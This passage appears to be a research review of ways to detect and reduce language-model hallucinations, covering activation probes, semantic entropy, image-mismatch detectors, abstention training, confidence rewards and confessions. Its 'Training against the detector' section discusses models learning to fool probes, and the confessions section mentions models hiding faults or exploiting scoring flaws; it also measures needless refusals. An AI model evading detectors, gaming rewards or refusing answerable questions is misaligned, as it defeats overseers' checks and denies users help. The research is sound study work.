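Each detail gets the score of the token rated most likely to be wrong. In "born in 2002", only the last two digits may be wrong, so averaging over the phrase would weaken the signal.

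This simple classifier is a linear probe. The researchers also tried a LoRA probe, which adds small trainable adjustments to the model's layers. It is more accurate but can change what the model writes, unless training also penalises such changes. These are the AUROC scores for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
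| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes were not trained on HealthBench or MATH, so they work beyond the subjects they learned from. The comparison is less one-sided for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, where semantic entropy scored 0.85 on MATH, slightly higher than the linear probe.

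The results seem to contradict the 2024 study, in which a classifier trained on activations scored only 0.687, well below semantic entropy. The newer probes had much more training data, about 25,000 responses instead of 400 questions from each set, and they read the activations at the detail itself. Orgad and colleagues found that where a probe reads the activations matters a lot. Semantic entropy is also poorly suited to long answers, because its developers designed it for sentences that make a single claim.

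All the probe scores on long answers measure agreement with Claude's labels, which contain errors. A human annotator agreed with 84 per cent of the labels in a sample of 50. When Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 81 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged details.

The probes also don't target wrong relationships between real things. "Marie Curie discovered penicillin" names a real person and a real drug, so it contains no invented detail to detect. The probes don't target claims that conflict with a supplied document either. CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes to detect such conflicts in 2024, which is closer to what is needed to detect unfaithful summaries.

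### What the probe is reading

A probe trained on one model also worked when that model read text written by another. Its AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the first model's own text. Probes on larger models did better, whichever model had written the text.

This is useful because an open model could monitor the output of a closed one. If one model can produce nearly the same signal by reading another's answer, much of the signal must come from the text and the reading model's own knowledge. This suggests that the probe mostly isn't detecting a record of guessing that only the answering model has.

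Two later studies tested probes on other models. Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* repeated Ferrando and colleagues' work on known and unknown names with a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. A linear probe distinguished the two kinds of name with an AUROC of 0.887, and the best single feature scored 0.814, but the difference was not statistically significant. Recognising a name is easier than judging a claim about it.

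Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained probes on Gemma 3 12B to check details in long answers. In validation, where another model had already marked out the details, the main probe had an AUROC of 0.94. In the finished system, where a second probe had to find the details first, 85 per cent of the warnings were right, but the system caught only 56 per cent of the hallucinations. A high score on prepared examples can overstate how many errors a working detector will catch.

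### Detecting mirages

Two 2026 studies apply these ideas to mirages. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for answers that don't depend on the image the model was given. They ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the answer given with the image as mirage-like if the answer without it matched and used similar words, and as genuine if the model objected that the image was missing.

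To stop the probes from learning which topics produce mirages, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. They then paired a mirage-like answer with a genuine one to nearly the same question about the same image. On these pairs, linear probes on two models were right 57 to 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy varied with the model, the question set and where the probe read the activations. A classifier given only the words of the answers scored between 45 and 67 per cent. The activations therefore seem to contain some information beyond the answers' wording, though in one comparison the probe's accuracy was less than two percentage points higher than the classifier's.

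Another kind of probe, which used the change in activations when the image was removed, reached 97 per cent on some of these pairs. It has limited practical value because it requires a second run without the image. The labels came from comparing the answers with and without the image, so anyone who has done both runs can make that comparison directly.

Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that some mirages involve a false image represented in the activations, while others come from clues in the question's wording. Their evidence is that probes worked best on radiology questions whose wording contained few clues. Changing the activations would test this hypothesis better.

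*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) instead checks whether the image fits the question before releasing an answer. The detector uses CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text, to compare the question with small patches of the image at successive CLIP layers. If the image is relevant, the match should get stronger in the later layers. The detector needs no access to the model that answers the question.

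They tested it on 19,004 pairs of questions and images. A quarter had the correct image, and the rest had a black image, an unrelated one or a wrong one of the same kind. With an ordinary prompt, 14 models answered between 76 and 100 per cent of the questions with unsuitable images without expressing uncertainty. The CLIP detector let through 10 per cent of those images. Adding the model's own assessment of the image and other signals reduced this to between 8 and 10 per cent. (The paper's own rates are a quarter lower, because it divides by all the images, including the correct ones.)

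The same study compared several methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The test sets differ somewhat, so small gaps between these AUROC scores mean little:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.606 |
| Asking the model whether the image fits | 0.824 |
| Match between image and question in CLIP | 0.825 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.903 |
| Combined detector | 0.918 |

Semantic entropy is bad at detecting mirages because a model that fills in the most likely image may describe much the same one every time. The probe's score shows that the activations contain a strong signal that the image is wrong, yet with an ordinary prompt the model answered 98 per cent of the questions paired with unsuitable images. A prompt that made it classify the image before answering reduced this to about 10 per cent, so this model could report the mismatch when asked. For Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the same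 prompt left the rate at 79 per cent.

Wrong images of the right kind are again the hardest to detect. On one set of chest X-rays, the CLIP match did no better than chance at distinguishing the correct X-ray from someone else's (AUROC 0.497). The combined detector's exact error rate is also uncertain, because twice as many unsuitable images got through when the researchers recalculated one version with the same features and settings.

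The detector also rejects many correct images. The CLIP version classified 83.5 per cent of all inputs correctly and wrongly accepted unsuitable images in another 7.5 per cent, which leaves 9 per cent for other errors. Black images were easy to detect, so most of these errors must be correct images that it rejected. Correct images were only a quarter of the inputs, so it may have rejected as many as 36 per cent of them. Ahmed and colleagues found that a model trained to decline kept more accuracy than any detector they tried, when each refused the same share of valid questions.

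### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | About ten extra answers and a model to group them, but no labels | Guesses that change between attempts | Errors and overstatements the model repeats |
| Semantic entropy probe | Activations, plus many repeated answers during training | The same guesses, at less cost | The same errors, and some of the guesses |
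| Probe for invented details | Activations and thousands of labelled details | Invented names, dates and citations, as they appear | Wrong links between real things, and many errors based on a strong association |
| Probe with and without the image | Activations from two runs, and labelled answers | Answers that don't depend on the image | Reasons for the answer, such as clues in the question |
| CLIP detector | The image and the question | Black and unrelated images | Similar wrong images, and errors about the correct image |

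People who use a model only through a company's API usually can't read its activations. They can repeat the question, or run the answer through an open model and apply a probe to that model's activations. A company that runs its own model can also probe it directly, and a linear probe adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer once the company has paid for the labels to train it.

None of these methods directly tests whether a claim goes beyond what a document says, so they can miss an unsupported claim that happens to be true.

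### How many warnings are right?

How often a detector's warnings are correct depends on how common unsupported claims are. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of unsupported claims (its sensitivity) and passes 90 per cent of supported ones (its specificity). If 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, it flags 45 of them, but also 95 of the 950 supported claims. Only 45 of its 140 warnings, or about one in three, are correct.

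In general, if b is the share of claims that are unsupported, the share of warnings that are right is

sensitivity × b / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

The same detector looks much better where errors are common:

| Unsupported claims | Errors caught per 1,000 claims | False alarms | Warnings that are right | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 5 |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% | 20 |
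| 40% | 360 | 60 | 86% | 40 |

AUROC doesn't show this difference because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. Researchers often test detectors on prompts that provoke hallucinations, so the share of warnings that are correct will usually be higher in their tests than in ordinary use. As models improve and make fewer errors, a larger share of the same detector's warnings will be false alarms.

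Real detectors for long answers are not yet this good. At 90 per cent specificity, Obeso and colleagues' best probe detected 72 per cent of the unsupported details on LongFact. If 5 per cent of claims were unsupported, just over a quarter of the claims it flagged would actually be unsupported. The researchers also used their probes to stop Llama-3.3-70B from answering when a claim was flagged. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also removed about half of the correct answers, and the researchers consider the probes too unreliable for production use.

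A warning that is right one time in three can still be useful if claims are quick to check. In the 5 per cent example, an editor who checks the 140 flagged claims will find 45 of the 50 errors, and only 5 of the 860 unflagged claims will be wrong. But software that deletes every flagged claim would remove 95 sound claims along with the 45 errors. A stricter threshold for flagging claims reduces false alarms but leaves more errors unflagged.

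The problem is worse for mirage detectors, because most images that people upload are presumably the right ones. If 10 of 1,000 images were unsuitable, the CLIP detector would catch about 9. If it rejected 36 per cent of the right images, it would also turn away 356 people.

### Training against the detector

Developers could use a hallucination detector to train the model, by rewarding answers that the detector passes. But the model might learn to evade the detector instead of making fewer errors. It could write false claims in a style that the detector passes, or its activations could change so that the probe no longer detects false claims. Research on lie detectors, reviewed in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), suggests that such training can produce either honesty or evasion, depending on the set-up.

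Prasad and colleagues tried this on hallucinations with Gemma 3 12B. When their probes flagged a detail, the model had to keep it, retract it or correct it. Other probes then scored each retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning rewarded the model for high scores. Scoring with probes cost about a ninetieth as much per reward as having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the facts by searching the web.

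The researchers calculated these rewards from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it read the new model's text. The new model therefore couldn't earn a reward by changing its own activations. It could still have learned to write text that misled the probes, so the researchers had Gemini check the facts separately.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58 per cent, mostly by correcting answers as the model wrote them. Without the probes and corrections, the trained model hallucinated only 10 per cent less than the original. Inserting corrections into the answer reduced later errors, which accounted for another 35 points, and the corrections themselves accounted for 13. Using the probes and inserted corrections with the original model cut hallucinations by roughly 30 per cent.

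The 10 per cent reduction is probably real. The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer. The reward probes also worked equally well on both models' activations, so the signal remained usable after training in this experiment.

However, Gemini had also labelled the probes' training data. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, the probes could have learned to accept it too, and the final check would not have revealed this. The researchers audited some labels by hand, which makes this less likely. They also warn that longer training might teach a model to evade the probes. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary by the company that did the research, calls the result "only a first data point".

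*Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026) also reports encouraging results, for models that interpret satellite and aerial images. The model revised its answers using feedback from a detector. During training, the reward for avoiding hallucinations rose from about 0.14 to above 0.90, while the reward for accuracy rose from a low of 0.42 to about 0.90. Training rewarded accuracy directly, so its rise doesn't show that the detector's feedback made the model more accurate, though accuracy need not have risen if the model had only learned to fool the detector.

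A Stanford student project had a worse result when it trained a very small model on arithmetic puzzles (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*). A linear probe could identify the model's correct solutions almost perfectly, but when the students added the probe's score to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. The task and model are very different from those in the Gemma study, so this is weak evidence about hallucinations. It shows, however, that a probe that accurately detects correct answers can still be a harmful training reward.

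A better test would continue the training for much longer and check for evasion in two ways. People who did not help label the probe's training data would count the model's errors to see whether it had improved, and the researchers would train a new probe on the finished model. If errors remained and only the new probe could find them, training would have changed the signal without removing it. If neither probe could find them, training might have removed the signal and left the errors.

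## Can models be trained to say when they are guessing?

Training can make a model flag many more of its guesses, but the flags are less reliable on kinds of questions the training didn't cover, and some methods make the model refuse questions it could have answered. The four main approaches researchers have tried are training a model to abstain, rewarding it for stating an accurate confidence, asking it for a separate confession after the answer, and teaching it to report its internal states. A plain instruction to flag missing information needs no training, and in some tests it worked about as well as simple abstention training.

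### Teaching "I don't know"

To train a model to abstain when it lacks a fact, developers first have to find out which facts it lacks. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, did this in two steps:

1. The model answers every question in a training set once. A question counts as known if the model's answer is correct, and as unknown if it isn't.
2. Fine-tuning trains the model to give the correct answer to every question, followed by "I am sure" for known questions and "I am unsure" for unknown ones.

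A variant replaces the answers to unknown questions with an expression of uncertainty. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses "I don't know" as the replacement. Training a model to state unfamiliar facts may encourage guessing, and this variant avoids that.

A single attempt is a crude test of knowledge, because a model that guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore also asked each question ten times and treated the half with the most varied answers as unknown. This catches more lucky guesses, but a misconception that the model repeats every time counts as knowledge.

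R-Tuning ranked right answers above wrong ones better than ordinary fine-tuning did in 10 of 12 comparisons. The two exceptions were on subjects outside the training data. The models tested are long obsolete, and newer work often uses reinforcement learning instead.

A common training algorithm samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *TruthRL* (2025) points out that a model trained this way can learn to prefer abstaining to giving a wrong answer only if abstaining scores higher, such as 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

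This reward can also lead a model to abstain on every question if it is likely to be wrong on many of the training questions. All the answers in a group then get the same score, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce and the model can't recover. *KARL* (2026) calls this "abstention collapse".

Developers can adjust the reward a model receives for abstaining. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely lowering accuracy, particularly in larger models.

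### Reasoning and unanswerable questions

Some questions have no definite answer, however much a model has learned. For example, nobody can work out a dog's dose of a drug prescribed by body weight without knowing what the dog weighs. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some leave out necessary details, while others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. A response counts as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, points out the problem or declines to answer.

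Models that reason at length may notice such problems less often. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were made from, and found that the reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average. They did worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. Giving one of them more tokens for reasoning made it more accurate on answerable questions, but did not improve its abstention and sometimes made it worse. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

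Intermediate versions of Tulu 3 suggest that rewarding correct answers to problems with checkable solutions contributes to the problem. Abstention improved in most categories as the model learned from example answers and then from preferences, but fell when the developers introduced this reward. The exception was questions with missing details, where abstention had already dropped sharply during training on example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples included too few questions of this kind.

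The finding still holds for open models in 2026. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, from six families, with their non-reasoning versions. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the non-reasoning versions were better at abstaining. The prompt warned every model that information might be missing, which made this a demanding test of the claim.

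The reasoning models also did worse than 83 human volunteers. That comparison is less fair because the volunteers first saw examples of both kinds of question and then only had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable". When the models failed, they tended to fill in a typical value for the missing number, such as the number of students on a campus, and calculate with it.

None of this shows how the newest proprietary models behave. GPT-6 Astra is much better than its predecessor at reporting that a search tool is missing, and Gemini 4 Argon rarely gives a wrong answer when it could decline. But neither result measures whether a model detects that a question leaves out a necessary detail.

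### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

Reasoning models often detect that information is missing but still give a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning traces than in the final answers. In Tsvilodub and colleagues' tests, models needed at most about a quarter of the trace to identify the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it.

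Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured the two steps separately. A language model read each trace to see whether it mentioned the missing information, then checked whether the final answer abstained. They compared the original models with three remedies:

- a prompt telling the model to check first whether it had all the necessary information
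- simple reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and appropriate abstentions
- "Judge-Then-Solve", which trains the model to write an explicit verdict on whether the question is answerable, and to stop immediately if it isn't

The first two columns of figures below are for questions with missing information. The last two are for complete questions.

| Model and method | Noticed (%) | Abstained (%) | Needlessly refused (%) | Answered correctly (%) |
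|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, original | 45.3 | 18.6 | 0.0 | 91.8 |
| With the prompt | 56.5 | 52.7 | 0.4 | 89.1 |
| With simple reinforcement learning | 64.7 | 52.7 | 0.6 | 90.3 |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 7.6 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, original | 52.9 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 97.5 |
| With the prompt | 72.8 | 65.8 | 1.2 | 94.0 |
| With simple reinforcement learning | 69.4 | 63.6 | 1.0 | 96.1 |
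| With Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9 | 72.4 | 5.3 | 93.4 |

The original Qwen model identified the problem in 52.9 per cent of cases but abstained in only 21.1 per cent. So in nearly a third of cases, it wrote that information was missing and then answered anyway. Judge-Then-Solve almost eliminated this failure in both models, partly because the training rewards the model for making its answer match its verdict. The training did not help Qwen identify more problems than the prompt did, and Qwen still missed more than a quarter of them.

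The training questions were mainly mathematical, but the tests also covered history, science and medical diagnosis, so these gains carried over to other subjects. However, Gu and colleagues ran each training set-up only once, and results can vary a lot between runs.

Tsvilodub and colleagues tried a different remedy, which penalises a model for continuing to reason after it has noticed the problem. If a trace has n sentences and sentence k is the first to mention missing information, the reward is

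0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Suppose a model notices the problem in sentence 5 and correctly abstains. Its reward is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.625 if it writes 20 sentences, and about 0.92 if it stops after sentence 6. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the problem later, but the researchers found that the traces mostly got shorter instead.

In four small models, this reward increased correct abstention by an average of 17.5 percentage points, according to the paper's results section (the abstract gives 14.7 per cent). Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. A simple length penalty also improved abstention but lowered accuracy by 9 points. Rewarding the right response without a length penalty improved abstention and lowered accuracy by 2 points. The main advantage of the more complicated reward is therefore that it also shortened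 the traces by 44 per cent.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

Abstention throws away an answer that might have been right. A model could instead give its best answer and state how likely it is to be correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with the reward

c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and q is the stated confidence. The first term rewards a right answer, and the second is the Brier penalty for inaccurate confidence. Suppose an answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right:

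| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

Stating 0.6 gives the highest average reward. In general, if p is the chance of being right and q is the stated chance, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, where it is p², so answers that are more likely to be right can earn more. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being correct.

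Both terms are necessary. With the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. The same trick can work even with both terms if the penalty is logarithmic instead of squared. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right, given with 60 per cent confidence, would then earn an average of 0.6 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.67. The total of −0.07 is less than the 0 earned by the wrong answer.

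Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and six other datasets. In the table, a lower calibration error and a higher AUROC are better.

| Measure | Original model | Right-or-wrong reward | Confidence reward |
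|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Other datasets: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other datasets: calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Other datasets: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The confidence reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. The confidence percentages were right on average, but they were only moderately good at identifying which answers were wrong (AUROC 0.69).

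On the other datasets, the calibration error was still 0.21, so a developer couldn't rely on the percentages there. The reward adjusts the model's confidence to match its success on the training questions, and new questions may be harder or easier. Training on mathematics gave a similar pattern, with a calibration error of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other datasets. Adding a short round of fine-tuning on example analyses of uncertainty reduced the 0.25 error to 0.18, but accuracy on those other datasets fell from 50.9 to 43.8 per cent.

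This reward never favours "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns an average of 0.01 if the model states its confidence accurately, while a deliberately wrong answer earns 0. The model therefore keeps guessing but gives its confidence in each guess as a percentage. This is useful only if the user sees the percentage, because a product that hid it would present every guess as an ordinary answer.

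### Separate confessions

If a model loses reward for admitting a fault, training may teach it to hide the fault. In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to avoid this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. After the model answers, it gets a second request to report any way in which the answer broke its instructions or fell short. The reward for this confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't change the reward for the answer. A model that invented a dose to complete a summary therefore loses no reward by admitting it afterwards.

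The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it for hallucination and deliberate misbehaviour, such as exploiting flaws in a task's scoring. The model often confessed when its answer had concealed a problem, but training made its confessions only modestly more honest.

Confessions work better for deliberate shortcuts than for hallucinations. A model that skipped a step and claimed to have done it usually has evidence of this in its context, but a model that recalled a false date as if it were true may not. It could then honestly report no errors even though the date is wrong. If a model recognises 60 of its 100 hallucinations, training it to be perfectly honest would reveal those 60 but not the other 40.

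The reward is similarly limited because someone has to judge whether a confession is honest, and a judge that can't independently check the date can't tell a correct "no errors" from a mistaken one. If the reward counted admissions without penalizing false ones, the model would also learn to confess to everything. Even without such training, some models in MirageBench reported more over-inference than the judge found, so a model that readily admits faults may still report them inaccurately.

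### Teaching models to report internal states

A model can use the visible text when it confesses, but introspection training is meant to teach it to report information that the text doesn't contain. Earlier attempts fell short of this. Some taught models to predict their own behaviour, which an outsider can also observe. Others, including *Steering Awareness*, taught models to detect patterns that researchers had injected, which don't occur in ordinary use.

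Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trains models to report ordinary internal states that researchers can check. He compares this ability to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. Many of his questions concern "experts", groups of parameters that some models switch on or off for each token, such as which expert the model ranked highest at layer 17 when it processed the word "cat". Others ask what probability the model assigned to the next word, or how widely it spread its probability over the alternatives.

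The correct answers come from the same computation that the training algorithm uses to adjust the model. Answers recorded earlier may no longer be true, because the parameters keep changing, and a model trained on them could learn only to guess what is typical for a word. To discourage such guessing, the training also gives less weight to questions whose answer is the usual one for that word.

The models learned to answer most of these types of question in ordinary conversation without losing their other abilities. They seemed unable to learn one type, which asked what share of the work the leading expert did. The detail they could report was also limited. Tiny rounding differences sometimes decide which of two nearly tied experts a model uses, and in those cases the trained model named one of the two but was effectively guessing.

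If a model could report how widely it spread its probability across possible words, that could help reveal guesses, since the finished text doesn't show this. It would still be an imperfect guide, because word probabilities also depend on phrasing and can be high for misconceptions.

So far, the skill has not transferred to claims about the world. In Geiping's tests, honesty, truthfulness and faithfulness were broadly unchanged after training. The models claimed human attributes, such as having a body, less often and did slightly better on some questions about themselves. This helps correct explanations that models borrow from people, but it doesn't help anyone find a factual error such as a false date. Most of the evidence comes from one fairly small model, and the training didn't reward the model for using its new ability to judge its answers. Adding such a reward is an obvious next step.

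### Simply asking

An instruction is easy to add and can change behaviour a lot. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when not to answer made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without significantly increasing needless abstentions. In Gu and colleagues' tests, a prompt did about as well as simple reinforcement learning.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses questions about images to compare a standard instruction to abstain with a much stronger one. It tests single models and systems that make several model calls in sequence. Each cell gives the result with the standard instruction, then the result with the stronger one.

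| Set-up | Answerable questions answered correctly (%) | Unanswerable questions declined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7 → 59.7 | 1.2 → 41.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, also stating its confidence | 57.7 → 56.7 | 26.6 → 56.7 |
| GPT-5, also stating its confidence | 62.8 → 60.8 | 39.0 → 42.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in sequence, also stating its confidence | 38.0 → 36.4 | 84.5 → 90.1 |

Stronger wording made Claude decline far more of the unanswerable questions, with little loss of accuracy on the others. It had much less effect on GPT-5. Combining several calls to Claude made it abstain even more often, but greatly reduced the number of correct answers.

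Marking inferences is harder than abstaining because the model has to decide separately about every claim. The closest evidence comes from studies of hedging, in which models told to hedge often did so in the wrong places. Damani and colleagues found that prompting also did little to improve stated confidence percentages. When they told the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty first, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

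An instruction such as "mark anything the source doesn't state as an inference" is still worth trying. In a summary of the headache trial, it should make the model more likely to mark a comment about older people. It would probably work less well on "The drug reduces headaches", because that sentence looks like a restatement. An instruction to keep the number of participants, their ages and the length of the trial is more specific, so it leaves less to the model's judgment.

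### What flagging costs

How often a model should abstain depends on how often users ask questions that lack necessary information. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions lack it. At the rates Gu and colleagues measured, the DeepSeek model with the prompt would abstain on 26 of those 50 and needlessly refuse 4 of the other 950. With Judge-Then-Solve, it would abstain on 44 and needlessly refuse 72. Switching Qwen from the prompt to Judge-Then-Solve would add about 3 useful abstentions and 39 needless refusals.

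That could be a good tradeoff in medicine, where an unsupported answer may do much more harm than a refusal. It seems a poor one for everyday questions, especially for Qwen. Asking for the missing detail would often be better than refusing, and less annoying when the model should have answered.

Hedging too often also does harm, though less visibly. If 5 of 100 claims are unsupported and a model marks 60 as uncertain, it may well catch all 5, but a reader who checks the marked claims will find that at least 55 were supported. Readers will probably learn to skip such warnings. A model that marked 10 claims and caught 4 of the 5 would miss one unsupported claim, but readers would have a reason to keep reading its warnings.

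Measuring only how many bad claims carry a flag would reward a model for hedging everything, so a fair test also has to count flags on claims that didn't need them. It also has to use questions unlike those in training. Otherwise a developer could easily mistake confidence tuned to one test for a general ability to recognise guesses.

### Unable, or never taught?

These experiments suggest that models sometimes fail to flag guesses because of their training rather than a lack of ability. The clearest cases are questions with missing information. In more than half of these, Qwen already wrote in its trace that something was missing, and a prompt or a modest amount of training made it abstain much more often. A model that writes "the weight is missing" in its trace and then gives a dose has the information it needs to answer honestly.

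Damani and colleagues' results support the same explanation for some factual guesses. After training on right-or-wrong rewards, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its correct answers from its errors (AUROC 0.50), but the probabilities it assigned to the words in those answers had an AUROC of 0.72. The model's computations therefore contained a signal that its stated confidence didn't reflect. Training with a different reward produced stated confidence nearly as informative as the word probabilities.

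This doesn't prove that the trained model was reporting an internal state. The researchers also trained a separate model to read the questions and answers and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. On HotpotQA it scored 0.66, close to the 0.69 of the model trained with the confidence reward, so most of the information in the stated confidence could be inferred from the questions and answers alone. The gap was wider on the other datasets, where the separate model scored 0.58 and the model trained with the confidence reward scored 0.68. That could be because the latter had privileged access to its own computations, or simply because its training generalised better.

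Training can also create an ability rather than bring out an existing one. Judge-Then-Solve raised the share of problems that the DeepSeek model detected from 45.3 to 88.7 per cent. The original model's activations may have already encoded the additional problems without its output mentioning them, or the model may have learned to check for them during training. A probe on the original model's activations could help distinguish these two explanations.

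When an error comes from a strong association, the model probably fails to flag it because it is unable to. Cheang and colleagues' refusal training worked much less well on these errors than on made-up answers about unfamiliar subjects. More practice at flagging guesses is therefore unlikely to help much with them, and the model needs better information or an outside check.
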